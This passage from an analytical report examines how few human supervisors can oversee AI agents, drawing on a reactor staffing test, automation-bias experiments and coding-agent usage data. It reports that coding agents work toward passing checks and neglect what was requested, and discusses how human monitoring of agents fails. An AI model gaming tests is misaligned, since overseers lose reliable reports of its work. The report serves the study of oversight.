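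The crew is a supervisor, who is also the shift manager, and two reactor operators. Like the commanders of DARPA's drone swarm, they have help. The plan assumes that other people handle refuelling, manage maintenance work at busy times and call outside agencies in an emergency. In the simulated shift in 2019, the crew could also direct four unlicensed operators.

Even with the plan approved, a company that wants to use it must request an exemption from the usual rules and show that its plant meets the plan's conditions. In 2025 the NRC approved a later NuScale design, the US460, which has six reactors instead of twelve, each more powerful. The NRC's *Topical Reports for the NuScale US460 Standard Design Approval* lists the staffing plan among the approved documents. In its evaluation of the US460, the NRC noted that the human factors work on the control room was unfinished. It accepted NuScale's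 process for completing that work and required later checks that operators could keep the plant safe. The main public evidence for a crew of three still seems to be the 2019 test, which simulated the older plant.

### The simulator test

NuScale ran the test in Corvallis, Oregon, in a full-size replica of the control room. Two crews each went through the same three scenarios, for six trials in all. The participants had already spent 260 hours in class and 120 in the simulator for an earlier, broader test of the control room. They then practised for another 30 hours.

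NuScale wanted scenarios that would push workload as high as the plant was ever likely to. It used a randomiser to pick events from a list of demanding tasks, and built them around accidents that need human action, trouble on several reactors and failures of the automation:

- In the first scenario, a reactor leaks coolant and the crew tries to add water, but the simulator damages the core whatever they do.
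- In the second, one reactor has a severe accident while the crew also has problems on another.
- In the third, a single event affects every reactor, and the crew shuts them all down by hand.

The participants didn't know what was coming, and only three of the 20 events had appeared in their practice sessions.

NuScale Power's *Revised Staffing Plan Validation Test Report* (2020) describes pass/fail limits that the company set before the test. Under one limit, the crew had to declare an emergency within 15 minutes of the start of the malfunction, including any time they took to notice it. Including that time is a good feature of the test because unnoticed problems caused the longest delays in Cummings and Mitchell's drone experiment.

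The operators also rated their own workload from 0 to 100 on an index developed by NASA. NuScale tested their situation awareness by asking them, during and after each scenario, about the state of the plant, what would change next and who was responsible for what. The OFFSET study of drone swarms had measured workload without counting what the commanders missed. NuScale's combination of measures makes it easier to tell whether a crew is comfortable with its workload or unaware of problems.

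### Results

To check that the three-person crews were ready for the 2019 test, NuScale first put them through the scenarios that the six-person crews had faced in 2016. This also allows a direct comparison of the two crew sizes.

| Trial | Tasks | Workload | Average awareness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six operators, 2016 scenarios | All completed | One person above 75 in one scenario | 93% |
| Three operators, 2016 scenarios | All timed tasks completed in time | Similar average to the six-person crews | 93% |
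| Three operators, 2019 scenarios | All but one completed | Averages of 13 to 21, depending on the role | **97%** |

In 2019, a crew left an administrative task with no time limit unfinished to deal with a problem on a reactor. A supervisor gave the highest workload score, an 80 for frustration, in the scenario that the crew could not win. NuScale's observers saw minor errors, mostly in communication and administration, but nobody operated the wrong equipment.

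Halving the crew made surprisingly little difference. This may be partly because the people in the smaller crews knew the plant better. The NRC's *Human Factors Engineering*, in its evaluation of the six-person plan, describes the training for the 2016 test as minimal compared with what operators at working reactors receive, and suggests that unfamiliarity may have raised its workload scores. NuScale had also improved the control room displays in the meantime. But average scores of 13 to 21 out of 100, in scenarios chosen for their difficulty, suggest that operators at this plant rarely have much to do.

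### What the test left open

Six trials are too few to rule out occasional failure. A crew that failed one hard scenario in five would still have about a 26% chance of passing six in a row. NuScale also ran the test itself, although it added observers who had not helped design the control room, and NRC staff reviewed video of every trial. The public version of the test report leaves out many of the time limits and most of the observers' comments. Because the plant had not been built, NuScale could check the simulator only against its own calculations of how the plant would behave.

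The NRC judged workload ratings against thresholds designed for a different measure. The thresholds came from military guidance on the share of time that a person is busy, in which anything under 75% is acceptable, 75% to 100% is undesirable and more than 100% is unacceptable. The ratings were on an index that stops at 100, so none could have counted as unacceptable. NuScale did set lower thresholds of its own, which triggered a closer look. The completed tasks are stronger evidence than the ratings.

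All three operators were in the control room throughout every trial, but the plan lets one be elsewhere on the site. It also lets a shift run short for up to two hours if someone is unexpectedly absent. When the NRC asked about the operator outside the room, NuScale replied that the plant leaves ample time for that person to return. The NRC accepted this, partly because one operator can carry out either of the two actions that matter most in an accident. This argument from the design is reasonable, but nobody tested the smallest crew that the plan allows in the room.

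A test made up of emergencies also can't show how operators perform when little is happening. The NRC recognised that operators with too little to do may drift into administrative work and be slow to notice a change. NuScale's broader test included quieter periods, and the crews reported very low workload but still answered 94% of the awareness questions correctly. The alarms also reassured the NRC, as did the fact that a slow response would rarely matter. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards supported the plan but was more cautious. It warned that operators might become over-confident in the computer displays, and recommended drills in which the displays fail completely or, more confusingly, in part.

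### The missing observer

The plan also removes the shift technical advisor, a job the NRC created after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. *Elimination of the Shift Technical Advisor for the NuScale Design* (Doane, 2021) describes the advisor as a person with engineering training who advises the shift manager in an emergency. The original guidance barred advisors from operating the controls or giving commands while in that role. Every working power reactor in the United States has an advisor on shift, though some combine the job with that of a senior operator. NuScale gave the advisor's remaining tasks to the supervisor and argued that the second senior operator could offer independent advice.

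Dennis Bley, a member of the advisory committee, accepted this for NuScale's plant but warned against treating it as a general rule. In *Perspective on an Independent Shift Technical Advisor*, he argues that a second operator solves the workload problem but, as part of the crew, may share its mistaken idea of what is happening. Bley cites an experiment by the Halden Reactor Project, a research programme in Norway, which placed the shift technical advisor at the supervisor's desk, at the next desk or in a separate room with its own displays. The researchers saw groupthink in both arrangements where the advisor sat with the crew, but none when the advisor was in another room. The crews preferred to have the advisor nearby, where supervisors often used the advisor as an extra pair of hands.

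NRC staff played down this result because the groupthink had done no harm in the experiment. Bley replied that this was luck, and compared the staff's reasoning to that of managers before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, who took a seal's partial erosion as proof of a safety margin. His objection is sound, since a handful of simulated accidents can't show that a shared mistake is harmless. The committee recommended adding independent engineering expertise to the crew while the first plant starts up.

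SCSP's plan for case officers includes a similar role, the Digital Counterintelligence Officer, who checks each operation for hostile interference. The Halden experiment suggests that this person should work apart from the case officers and read the logs directly. An agency short of staff will be tempted to have this person clear the case officers' backlog instead.

### Why the reactors can wait

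The case for this ratio also depended on the reactors' design, since the crews' performance alone would not have justified it at an ordinary plant. NuScale designed its reactors so that automatic systems bring each one to a safe state, where it stays for at least 72 hours without human action, even if some equipment fails. This covers every accident that the plant's licence requires it to withstand. For rarer accidents, in which several safety systems fail together, NuScale's risk assessment identified only two human actions as important. Both are simple, and one person can do either from the control room.

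Such a reactor therefore has a very long neglect time (the time it can run acceptably without attention), at least if "acceptably" means safely. If all twelve reactors shut down at once and each needed an hour of somebody's time, a single operator working through them in turn would reach the last one after 11 hours, with 61 hours to spare. Unlike Waymo's waiting cars in San Francisco, which got in each other's way, a reactor that has shut down mostly stays cool while it waits.

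The operators can also reduce their own workload. Bley explains that NuScale trains them to shut down any reactor that becomes confusing or burdensome, leave it to cool by itself and concentrate on the others. The plant loses the electricity from that reactor, but the company can accept that loss. This option was one of Bley's main reasons for agreeing that the plant could do without an independent advisor.

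The number of operators could still matter in rare accidents. In the most demanding case that NuScale Power describes for its 2016 test, the crew has about 90 minutes to add water. If that took 30 minutes per reactor, a single operator could save three reactors but not four. Only one of the 2019 scenarios included such an action, and the published descriptions don't mention several reactors needing it at once. NuScale considers even one such accident extremely unlikely. The chance of several at once depends on whether the reactors' safety systems can fail for a shared reason, and the advisory committee said it would check their independence when a company applies to build a plant.

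### What carries over to AI agents

Intelligence agencies could copy much of the test. An agency could give a team of officers a set of simulated conversations, introduce problems into many of them at once, and start timing when the problems begin. It should set the pass mark beforehand and test the team with as few people as it would ever have on duty. The simulator trials in 2019 took only three days, so a similar test needn't take long.

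The approved plan applies only if the plant needs no human action in the accidents it must withstand, the two important actions remain easy to recognise and do, and the control room keeps certain displays and alarms. Otherwise, somebody has to evaluate the workload again. When NuScale planned to raise the output of each reactor from 50 to 60 megawatts, the NRC considered whether the change might create new tasks for the operators. An agency might similarly approve a ratio of agents to case officers for one version of an AI agent, with a fixed set of tools and one kind of conversation.

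That approval would not last long. The NRC took two years from the 2019 test to its final decision, and an agency that replaced its model every six months would use four versions in that time. The agency would have to repeat the test for each new model, or at least for each one that behaved differently. Reactor designers can list what they have changed, but it is harder to tell whether a new model behaves differently, because it may be better at nearly everything and still handle a frightened person worse.

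The biggest difference is the safe state. An AI agent that drafts reports or searches archives has a fairly good one, because it can stop. In an early conversation with a stranger, the agent could send a short message saying it will be away until Monday, which might give the officer a few days. Once the stranger has taken a risk by replying, though, even a polite delay isn't reliably safe, because they may tell a colleague or go to the police in the meantime. An agency could let one officer supervise many early conversations but very few in which the other person has taken a risk, moving each conversation to a smaller caseload as the danger to that person grows.

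A reactor also has instruments that measure temperature, pressure and water level, and its designers know which readings indicate a problem, so the NRC could rely on alarms to alert a bored crew. No instrument measures whether a foreign official has become suspicious, and a hostile service that has taken over the conversation will try to make it look normal. An agency would need to test how often its software misses either problem before relying on alerts as the NRC did.

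## Laboratory experiments on why people miss a machine's errors

An officer who opens the right conversation in time can still read straight past the error in it. To catch an error, a supervisor has to look in the right place and then recognise what is wrong, so the chance of a catch is the product of two others:

P(catch) = P(look) × P(recognise, given a look)

Suppose again that an officer can read 40 conversations properly in a day and recognises six in ten of the serious errors in them. Suppose also that one conversation in a hundred goes seriously wrong on any given day. These invented numbers illustrate what happens when an agency assigns the same officer ten times as many conversations.

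| | 40 conversations | 400 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Serious errors per day | 0.4 | 4 |
| Chance that the officer looks | 100% | 10% |
| Chance of recognising an error, given a look | 60% | 60% |
| Chance of catching an error | 60% | 6% |
| Errors caught per day | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Errors missed per day | 0.16 | **3.76** |

The officer still reads 40 conversations, so they catch the same number of errors as before but miss more than twenty times as many.

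The officer could instead skim all 400. Skimming catches more errors than reading 40 closely if the officer recognises more than 6% of the errors while skimming. That is likely for crude errors, such as a leaked name, but doubtful for a slow change of tone. Software could also choose which 40 to read, but this raises P(look) only for errors the software can detect.

Adding staff makes it more likely that someone will check a machine's output, but does much less to help that person recognise an error. Psychologists have found that people are surprisingly unlikely to recognise errors even when they have plenty of time and all the information they need.

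### Relying on an aid

The British psychologist Norman Mackworth began this research in the 1940s because radar operators were missing signals on long watches. He had people watch a pointer that moved round a dial in regular steps and report the occasional double step. Over a two-hour watch, they missed more double steps after the first half hour. Bainbridge's half-hour limit comes from this line of work. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signals in such experiments vanish, while a radiologist's image stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. A transcript also stays available, so Mackworth's result applies better to an officer who watches live alerts than to one who reads logs.

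In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) studied people who, unlike Mackworth's watchers, had an automatic monitor and had to notice when it failed. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft for four half-hour sessions, steering and managing fuel by hand while software monitored for malfunctions. For some, the software caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people whose software's reliability was constant were substantially worse than the others at noticing the malfunctions it had missed.

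The worse group included people whose software was constantly poor, so the group can't have relaxed just because the software was good. More likely, they settled on how much attention it needed and stopped revising that estimate. When monitoring was their only task, people noticed failures very efficiently, whether or not the software's reliability varied. That is encouraging for an agency that can afford officers who only read, but an officer who also attends meetings and writes reports is more like the people who had to steer while monitoring.

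In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment that separated two ways an automated aid can mislead. A person makes an *omission* error by missing a problem because the aid didn't report it, and a *commission* error by following the aid's wrong advice. According to Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, eighty students flew simulated flights with 100 events that each required a decision. Half the students had an aid that announced events and recommended responses, but it failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The researchers told the students that the aid was fallible and that the gauges and map on the same screen were always right.

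| Average errors per person | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 ordinary events | 5.0 | 16.2 |
| Six events on which the aid was silent | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Six events on which the aid was wrong | 3.9 | About 0 |
| All 100 events | 11.3 | 16.3 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Those with the aid also followed about two-thirds of its six wrong instructions, although a glance at the gauges would have revealed the errors. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

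Excessive faith in the aid doesn't fully explain this. On average the students thought it announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%, and they still didn't check it. Those who thought the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges made more errors of both kinds, and those who thought it often gave wrong instructions made fewer. Warning an officer that an AI agent makes mistakes may therefore not be enough to get the officer to look for them.

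Modern systems' errors are also harder to notice than a gauge in the red zone, because they are well written. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people took ChatGPT's fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy.

### Rare errors are harder to catch

In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner used a simulated baggage search to test how well people find a target that rarely appears. According to figures in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half the bags contained one and 30% when one bag in a hundred did, even though the rarer targets were no better hidden.

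The effect gets much stronger when the target is very rare. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a game in which players screened luggage for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared in more than 1% of searches. Thirty kinds each appeared in fewer than 0.15% of searches, and players spotted them only 27% of the time, as the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports.

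Professionals also miss rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners, though factors other than the rarity of targets contribute to those rates.

People miss rare targets partly because they look less. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* notes that searchers fix their eyes on fewer objects in each image as targets become rarer. An officer can similarly open a conversation, count it as read and never reach the message that matters. People also want more evidence before they call something a target. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (2026), Caruso, Fox and colleagues explain that researchers consistently find this shift in threshold, while the ability to tell a target from a harmless object hardly changes.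 The shift is sensible, because if almost every suspicious-looking conversation has turned out to be harmless, the next one probably is too.

This suggests that the effect depends on what people learn about their past decisions, and several recent experiments support that. In tests with road hazards and images of blood cells, people became more reluctant to report rare targets only when researchers told them after each decision whether they had been right. Case officers seldom get such prompt feedback, so they might be less affected than airport screeners. But they will still form an impression of how rare errors are, and if they never learn about the ones they missed, they will think errors are rarer than they are.

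All these experiments used pictures or simple displays, so an officer reading messages would not necessarily miss 30% or 73% of rare errors. The reasons people miss them apply to text as well.

### Whether total harm still falls as systems improve

Better AI agents make fewer errors, but supervisors probably catch a smaller share of those that remain. Whether fewer errors get through depends on which change is larger. In Wolfe's experiment, people missed 7% of targets when half the bags contained one, and 30% when one bag in a hundred did. At those rates, 1,000 bags would produce 35 misses out of 500 targets in the first case and three out of ten in the second. Targets became 50 times rarer but misses only about 12 times rarer, because people missed a larger share of them.

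The game data are less reassuring. In a million searches, an item that appears 1% of the time turns up 10,000 times, and players who miss 8% would miss it 800 times. An item that appears 0.1% of the time turns up 1,000 times, and players who miss 73% would miss it 730 times. The second item is ten times rarer, but the number of misses is only 9% lower. This comparison is rough because both percentages are averages over many items with different frequencies.

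This effect is limited because supervisors can't miss more than all of the errors. If they miss 30% of errors today, a new system that makes fewer than 30% as many will leave fewer undetected, even if supervisors catch none of them. A large enough improvement therefore always reduces the number of missed errors, provided the agency runs the same number of systems.

An agency with better AI agents is unlikely to do that. Suppose the error rate in the opening example falls tenfold, to one conversation in a thousand per day, and the agency gives the officer 400 conversations instead of 40. There are still 0.4 serious errors a day, but the officer now reads only a tenth of the conversations. Even if the officer still recognises 60% of the errors they read, about 0.38 a day go undetected, compared with 0.16 before. Each person at the other end is about four times safer, but the agency harms more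 than twice as many people. If the officer recognised only 45% of the errors they read, the total would barely change, because they read so few conversations.

The errors that remain may also be more serious. Skitka's students made fewer errors with the aid than without it, so the aid helped if all errors are equally harmful. But they made more than half of their remaining errors on the 12 events where the aid had failed. Based on the averages in the table, the aid does more harm than good if an error on one of those events is more than about 1.8 times as harmful as an error on any other event. A difference that large seems quite possible when the aid is an AI agent that handles routine exchanges well but fails in unusual ones, such as when the other person is frightened or lying.

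### Identifying aircraft with an AI's advice

Students in a flight simulator are very different from national security staff. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; published in a journal in 2024) reports the most relevant large experiment. Horowitz and Kahn were partly interested in accidents such as the Patriot missile shootdowns of 2003. About 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail.

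After five practice rounds, each person did ten rounds with seven or ten seconds to answer. A supposed team member then usually gave a recommendation, and the person could change or keep their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether this adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had finished its testing and training, and whether its recommendation was right.

Reliance on the AI rose and then fell as people's background in AI increased. Horowitz and Kahn combined people's knowledge of AI, how much they had heard about it and how much they had used it into one index. The chance of someone switching their answer after the AI's advice was 20% at the bottom of the index, peaked at 25% for people with a moderate background and fell to 16% at the top. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well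 they understand it. If they are right, a short introductory course on AI could make officers rely on it more, but the experiment compared different people and didn't train anyone.

The study measured switching, which is a good decision when the adviser is right, so the curve shows who was more open to the AI's advice but not who relied on it too much. Participants also had good reason to accept help, since they got an average of 2.65 out of five practice rounds right, barely better than chance. The top of the curve is based on few people, at least for knowledge, because only 25 participants answered both quiz questions correctly.

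Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the original survey. This time they counted mistakes, using only the easier rounds, in which people could check the advice against the picture. Using a statistical model, they estimated that cadets had about an 8% chance of following the AI when it was wrong, compared with 18% for the public. Cadets also switched their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser that had finished its testing as for one that hadn't, while the public hardly distinguished between the two.

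Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the difference, but they acknowledge that they can't prove it. At least two other explanations are possible. The cadets got 77% of practice answers right, compared with 52% for the public, so they needed advice less, although the researchers tried to adjust for this in their statistical model. The public also answered the survey earlier, in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot and seen it make things up.

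Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that people reject good advice far more often than they accept bad advice. This result deserves more caution, because the 516 cadet trials they count are about as many as all the easier rounds in which an AI gave advice. The 45% therefore probably includes many rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer and the cadet sensibly kept it. People do sometimes reject good advice. In 1988, for example, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner although, according to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's computer had identified it correctly. But the experiment doesn't show how common such rejections are.

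The design also couldn't measure omission errors, because participants could correct an answer only after the adviser gave advice. An officer who supervises AI agents on the loop faces mostly omission errors.

### Whether a person and an AI do better together

A supervisor can also do damage by overruling a machine that was right. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 to compare people and AI working together with each working alone. On average, the combination did better than the person alone but worse than whichever of the two did better alone. This second gap was 0.23 standard deviations, a unit that puts results from different tasks on one scale.

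Most of the experiments behind that result used older AI that classified or predicted things and couldn't write. The same researchers have since built a version of the study that updates itself, using AI agents to find new papers and extract the results. The October 2026 release, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier study. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35. If scores follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.35 means the combination would beat the better partner only about 40% of the time.

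The gap may not have grown since 2024, because the margin of error around the new figure (0.18 to 0.52) includes the old one. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons measured the AI on its own, which is necessary to identify the better partner. The test is also slightly harsh on the combination, because it compares the combination with whichever partner scored higher in each experiment, partly by luck. Vaccaro and colleagues include only peer-reviewed papers, so the data probably cover few of the newest AI systems. They checked their AI agents' work by hand on only 30 papers at each stage, a small sample for a study that relies on AI to read hundreds.

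Removing the officer wherever the AI is better at the task would be a mistake if the officer is there to prevent rare disasters, because average performance shows little about how well the officer prevents them. Suppose an officer's interventions make 20 ordinary conversations slightly worse and stop one that would have sent someone to prison. An experiment that gave equal weight to the quality of all 21 conversations would record the interventions as a net loss.

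More usefully for an agency, combinations did better when the person and the AI had different parts of the task. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this is only a correlation, and that tasks that divide neatly may differ in other ways. Still, the finding suggests that an officer might contribute more by meeting the source or checking the story with another asset than by going over the same messages as the AI.

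### Remedies that researchers have tested

Airports already use one remedy, in which X-ray machines sometimes add a fake gun or bomb to the image of a real bag and tell the screener immediately afterwards that it was a test. Many countries require this, mainly to train screeners and monitor each one's performance. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether planted targets also help people find real ones. They asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in only 10% of the displays. When the researchers added 50 displays with feedback, either mixed in with the ordinary ones or as a batch, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays. They also searched for about a quarter of a second longer before deciding that there was no T.

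Further experiments by Becker and colleagues showed that the planted targets have to resemble the real ones. When people searched for both Ts and Os, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared among the planted targets. People searched better because they came to expect the target more often, not because of the feedback. An agency that planted only requests for money in its test conversations might therefore make officers better at spotting such requests but no better at noticing that someone is afraid.

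The evidence on side effects is mixed. Wolfe's group had earlier tried seven remedies, including slower responses and a second searcher. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and these also caused more false alarms. Becker's students, by contrast, raised hardly any false alarms under either condition. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted test cases did no better than having two people read each scan.

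Planted errors would be useful even if they didn't improve detection, because they measure it. Suppose an officer reads 40 conversations a day and one in a thousand contains a serious error. The officer will encounter one about every 25 working days, and a hundred in about ten years. With two planted errors a day, the officer would encounter a hundred in ten weeks and read about 5% more. If the officer catches 60 of them, the true detection rate is probably between 50% and 70%, at least for errors like the planted ones. The agency would have to reveal each test immediately so that the officer doesn't try to help a fictional person.

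In the experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, varying the software's reliability also helped people catch its errors. A 2016 review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that in other studies, too, people made more errors when their aid was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Few agencies would deliberately make an AI agent less reliable for ten minutes in every twenty while it wrote to real people. Planted errors might have some of the same effect, since they make the software look less reliable without putting anyone at risk.

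Another option is for the officer to decide before seeing the AI's answer. Mitchell and colleagues report that people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. In the aircraft experiment, everyone answered first, and the public then followed wrong AI advice about 18% of the time. Skitka's students, who saw the aid's instruction straight away, followed 65% of its wrong instructions. The tasks are too different for this to be a fair test of whether answering first helps, since Skitka's students were busy steering and their aid had usually been right before.

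Deciding first also takes time, because an officer who forms an independent view has to read the conversation, so the AI's summary no longer saves any work. This is practical for the few decisions that SCSP reserves for a person, such as whether to recruit. It would be much harder for hundreds of small approvals a day, the kind of work in which programmers develop approval fatigue.

In a second experiment, Skitka's group told some students that they *must* check the aid against the gauges, and added the word "Verify" to its messages for others. Neither measure significantly reduced errors. A second crew member didn't help either, although that person was also doing multiplication problems. Explaining the two kinds of error to students beforehand lowered the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.8 out of six to 2.6, but had no effect on how often they missed events that the aid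 hadn't announced. A later review by Parasuraman and Manzey, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. Skitka's result is compatible with this, since students who had heard the explanation still followed more than 40% of the wrong instructions.

Holding people accountable has produced better results, at least with students. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in 2000 that students made fewer errors of both kinds when they had to answer for their accuracy or their overall performance. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students tried to tell friend from enemy with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but the difference disappeared among those held accountable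 for their performance.

Holding people accountable didn't work as well with professionals. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues told some airline pilots in a simulator that they would be accountable, but this made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more, whatever the researchers had told them. That comparison came after the fact, so careful pilots may just have been more likely to say they felt accountable. Pilots are also accountable for their aircraft every working day, so an experimenter can add little, and the same may be true of experienced case officers.

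## Software developers who supervise several coding agents

Programmers were the first large group of workers to supervise AI agents every day, and the companies that sell the agents can count nearly every approval, refusal and interruption. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that software engineering made up almost half of the agent activity it examined on the company's developer platform. Anthropic says that people who use its coding agent, Claude Code, now spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

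Programming is also unusually easy to supervise. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026) treats it as an exception among uses of AI agents, because a computer can check much of the output and errors surface quickly. Developers can also throw bad code away before anyone uses it. A case officer has none of these advantages, so any trouble developers have with supervision will probably be worse for case officers.

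### Plans, permission prompts and finished changes

A developer gives the agent a task, such as fixing a fault in a login page. The agent reads the code, may propose a plan, edits files, runs commands such as automated tests, and uses the results to decide what to do next. Until recently, Claude Code asked permission by default before changing a file or running a command. The finished work usually becomes a pull request, a proposed change that a colleague can review before it joins the shared code. The developer can therefore check the plan, the individual actions or the result.

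While one agent works, the developer can start another. The practical number of agents depends on how long each runs before it stops. Anthropic found that the median stretch of uninterrupted work in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds. In early January 2026, only one stretch in a thousand was longer than about 45 minutes, though that length had nearly doubled in three months. If these stretches count as neglect time, the 2003 fan-out formula gives 1.75 for an agent that runs for 45 seconds and then needs a minute of attention, so the developer can't quite keep up with two. For an agent that runs for 45 minutes and then needs ten minutes of attention, the fan-out is 5.5. The newest models can run for longer, but they may also produce more for the developer to read each time they stop.

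### From approving actions to interrupting them

Anthropic found that newer users approve everything automatically in about 20% of their sessions, rising to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who have used it around ten times.

Anthropic thinks that experienced users still oversee their agents, but have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when it matters. If so, their oversight may be better directed, because approving a hundred harmless commands leaves them less attention for the one that looks wrong.

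Another, less favorable explanation is that some of the extra interruptions replace refusals. A newcomer who dislikes a step can refuse it at the prompt, but someone who has turned the prompts off has to interrupt. Anthropic reports the approval and interruption rates separately, so the people who approve everything may not be the ones who interrupt. It also acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction.

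Users often interrupt agents for reasons other than catching errors. In 32% of the interruptions in Anthropic's sample, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users already had what they needed or wanted to do the next step themselves. If the same proportions hold for experienced users, they correct the agent in about 3% of turns. Nobody has published the share of agents' mistakes that each group catches, so it isn't clear whether the shift is an improvement.

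Interrupting an agent is a reasonable way to supervise it when people can undo its actions. Only 0.8% of the actions in Anthropic's study appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A developer who steps in twenty minutes late can usually restore the earlier version of the code. The same delay could do far more harm for a case officer, because an AI agent that writes to potential assets mostly sends messages that nobody can take back.

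### How carefully people read permission prompts

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave an earlier figure of 93%. These rates don't prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were safe.

A better test is whether people refuse a clearly dangerous request. Anthropic had a research firm pay 1,053 professional testers to do coding tasks with the agent. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a dangerous command, which would not actually run. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

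The fall from 17% to 5% looks like approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to approve commands from the start. The testers also had no projects of their own at risk, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in showing that its customers could do without prompts. Even so, the prompts would be a reliable safeguard only if real developers were several times more careful than these testers.

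A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off, and by June 2026 nearly half of active users had written rules that let some commands run without an approval prompt.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of these rejections must be matters of taste, but they at least show that people are reading the plans. A plan arrives before the work starts, when the developer still remembers what they wanted, and one plan covers dozens of commands. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), a study of how developers supervise coding agents, found that developers put much of their effort into planning to reduce the supervision needed later. Some have several agents draft plans, then look for gaps where the drafts disagree.

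### Trusting the plan and the tests

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers set limits before starting an agent, planned with it, watched it work and reviewed the result. They also took shortcuts: some treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it would do, and some took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

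Both shortcuts save a lot of time and are often right. But a test covers only what its author thought to check, and an agent that works towards passing it may neglect everything else. *Building to the Test* (2026) asked agents to recreate a piece of software from a working original, then used 222 hidden tests to compare the copy's behaviour with the original's. In one version of the experiment, the agent had no access to the tests and had to decide for itself when it had finished. The paper concludes that coding agents deliver what people check rather than what they requested.

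An intelligence agency could easily create the same problem if it checked only whether its AI agents kept to their cover stories and got replies. A conversation could pass both checks while the other person grew more and more frightened.

### Twice the output and half the attention

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI. Output was measured by the number of pull requests each engineer got merged into the shared code. By April 2026, pull requests per active developer had risen from 21.2 a month to 44.3. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and attribute at least a 1.5-fold increase to AI. They can't tell how much of the remaining increase AI caused, because it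 came at about the same time for all the developers.

The company's pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier number, but the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. Meanwhile, the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%.

| For every 100 pull requests in early 2025 | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
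|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| With a comment from a human reviewer | 39 | 65 |
| With any human review | 89 | 211 |
| With no human review | 11 | **99** |

The reviewers therefore did more work, and they commented on about two-thirds more changes. But the number of changes that no human reviewed rose ninefold.

Despite this, the share of changes that developers later reversed (reverts) did not rise. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right, but it is much weaker evidence that the code is as good as before. A revert happens only if somebody notices a problem and decides that undoing the change is the best response, so the count excludes security holes nobody has found, faults that someone repairs months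 later, and code that works but that nobody at the company understands. If people read less of the code, they may also find fewer of the faults that would lead to a revert.

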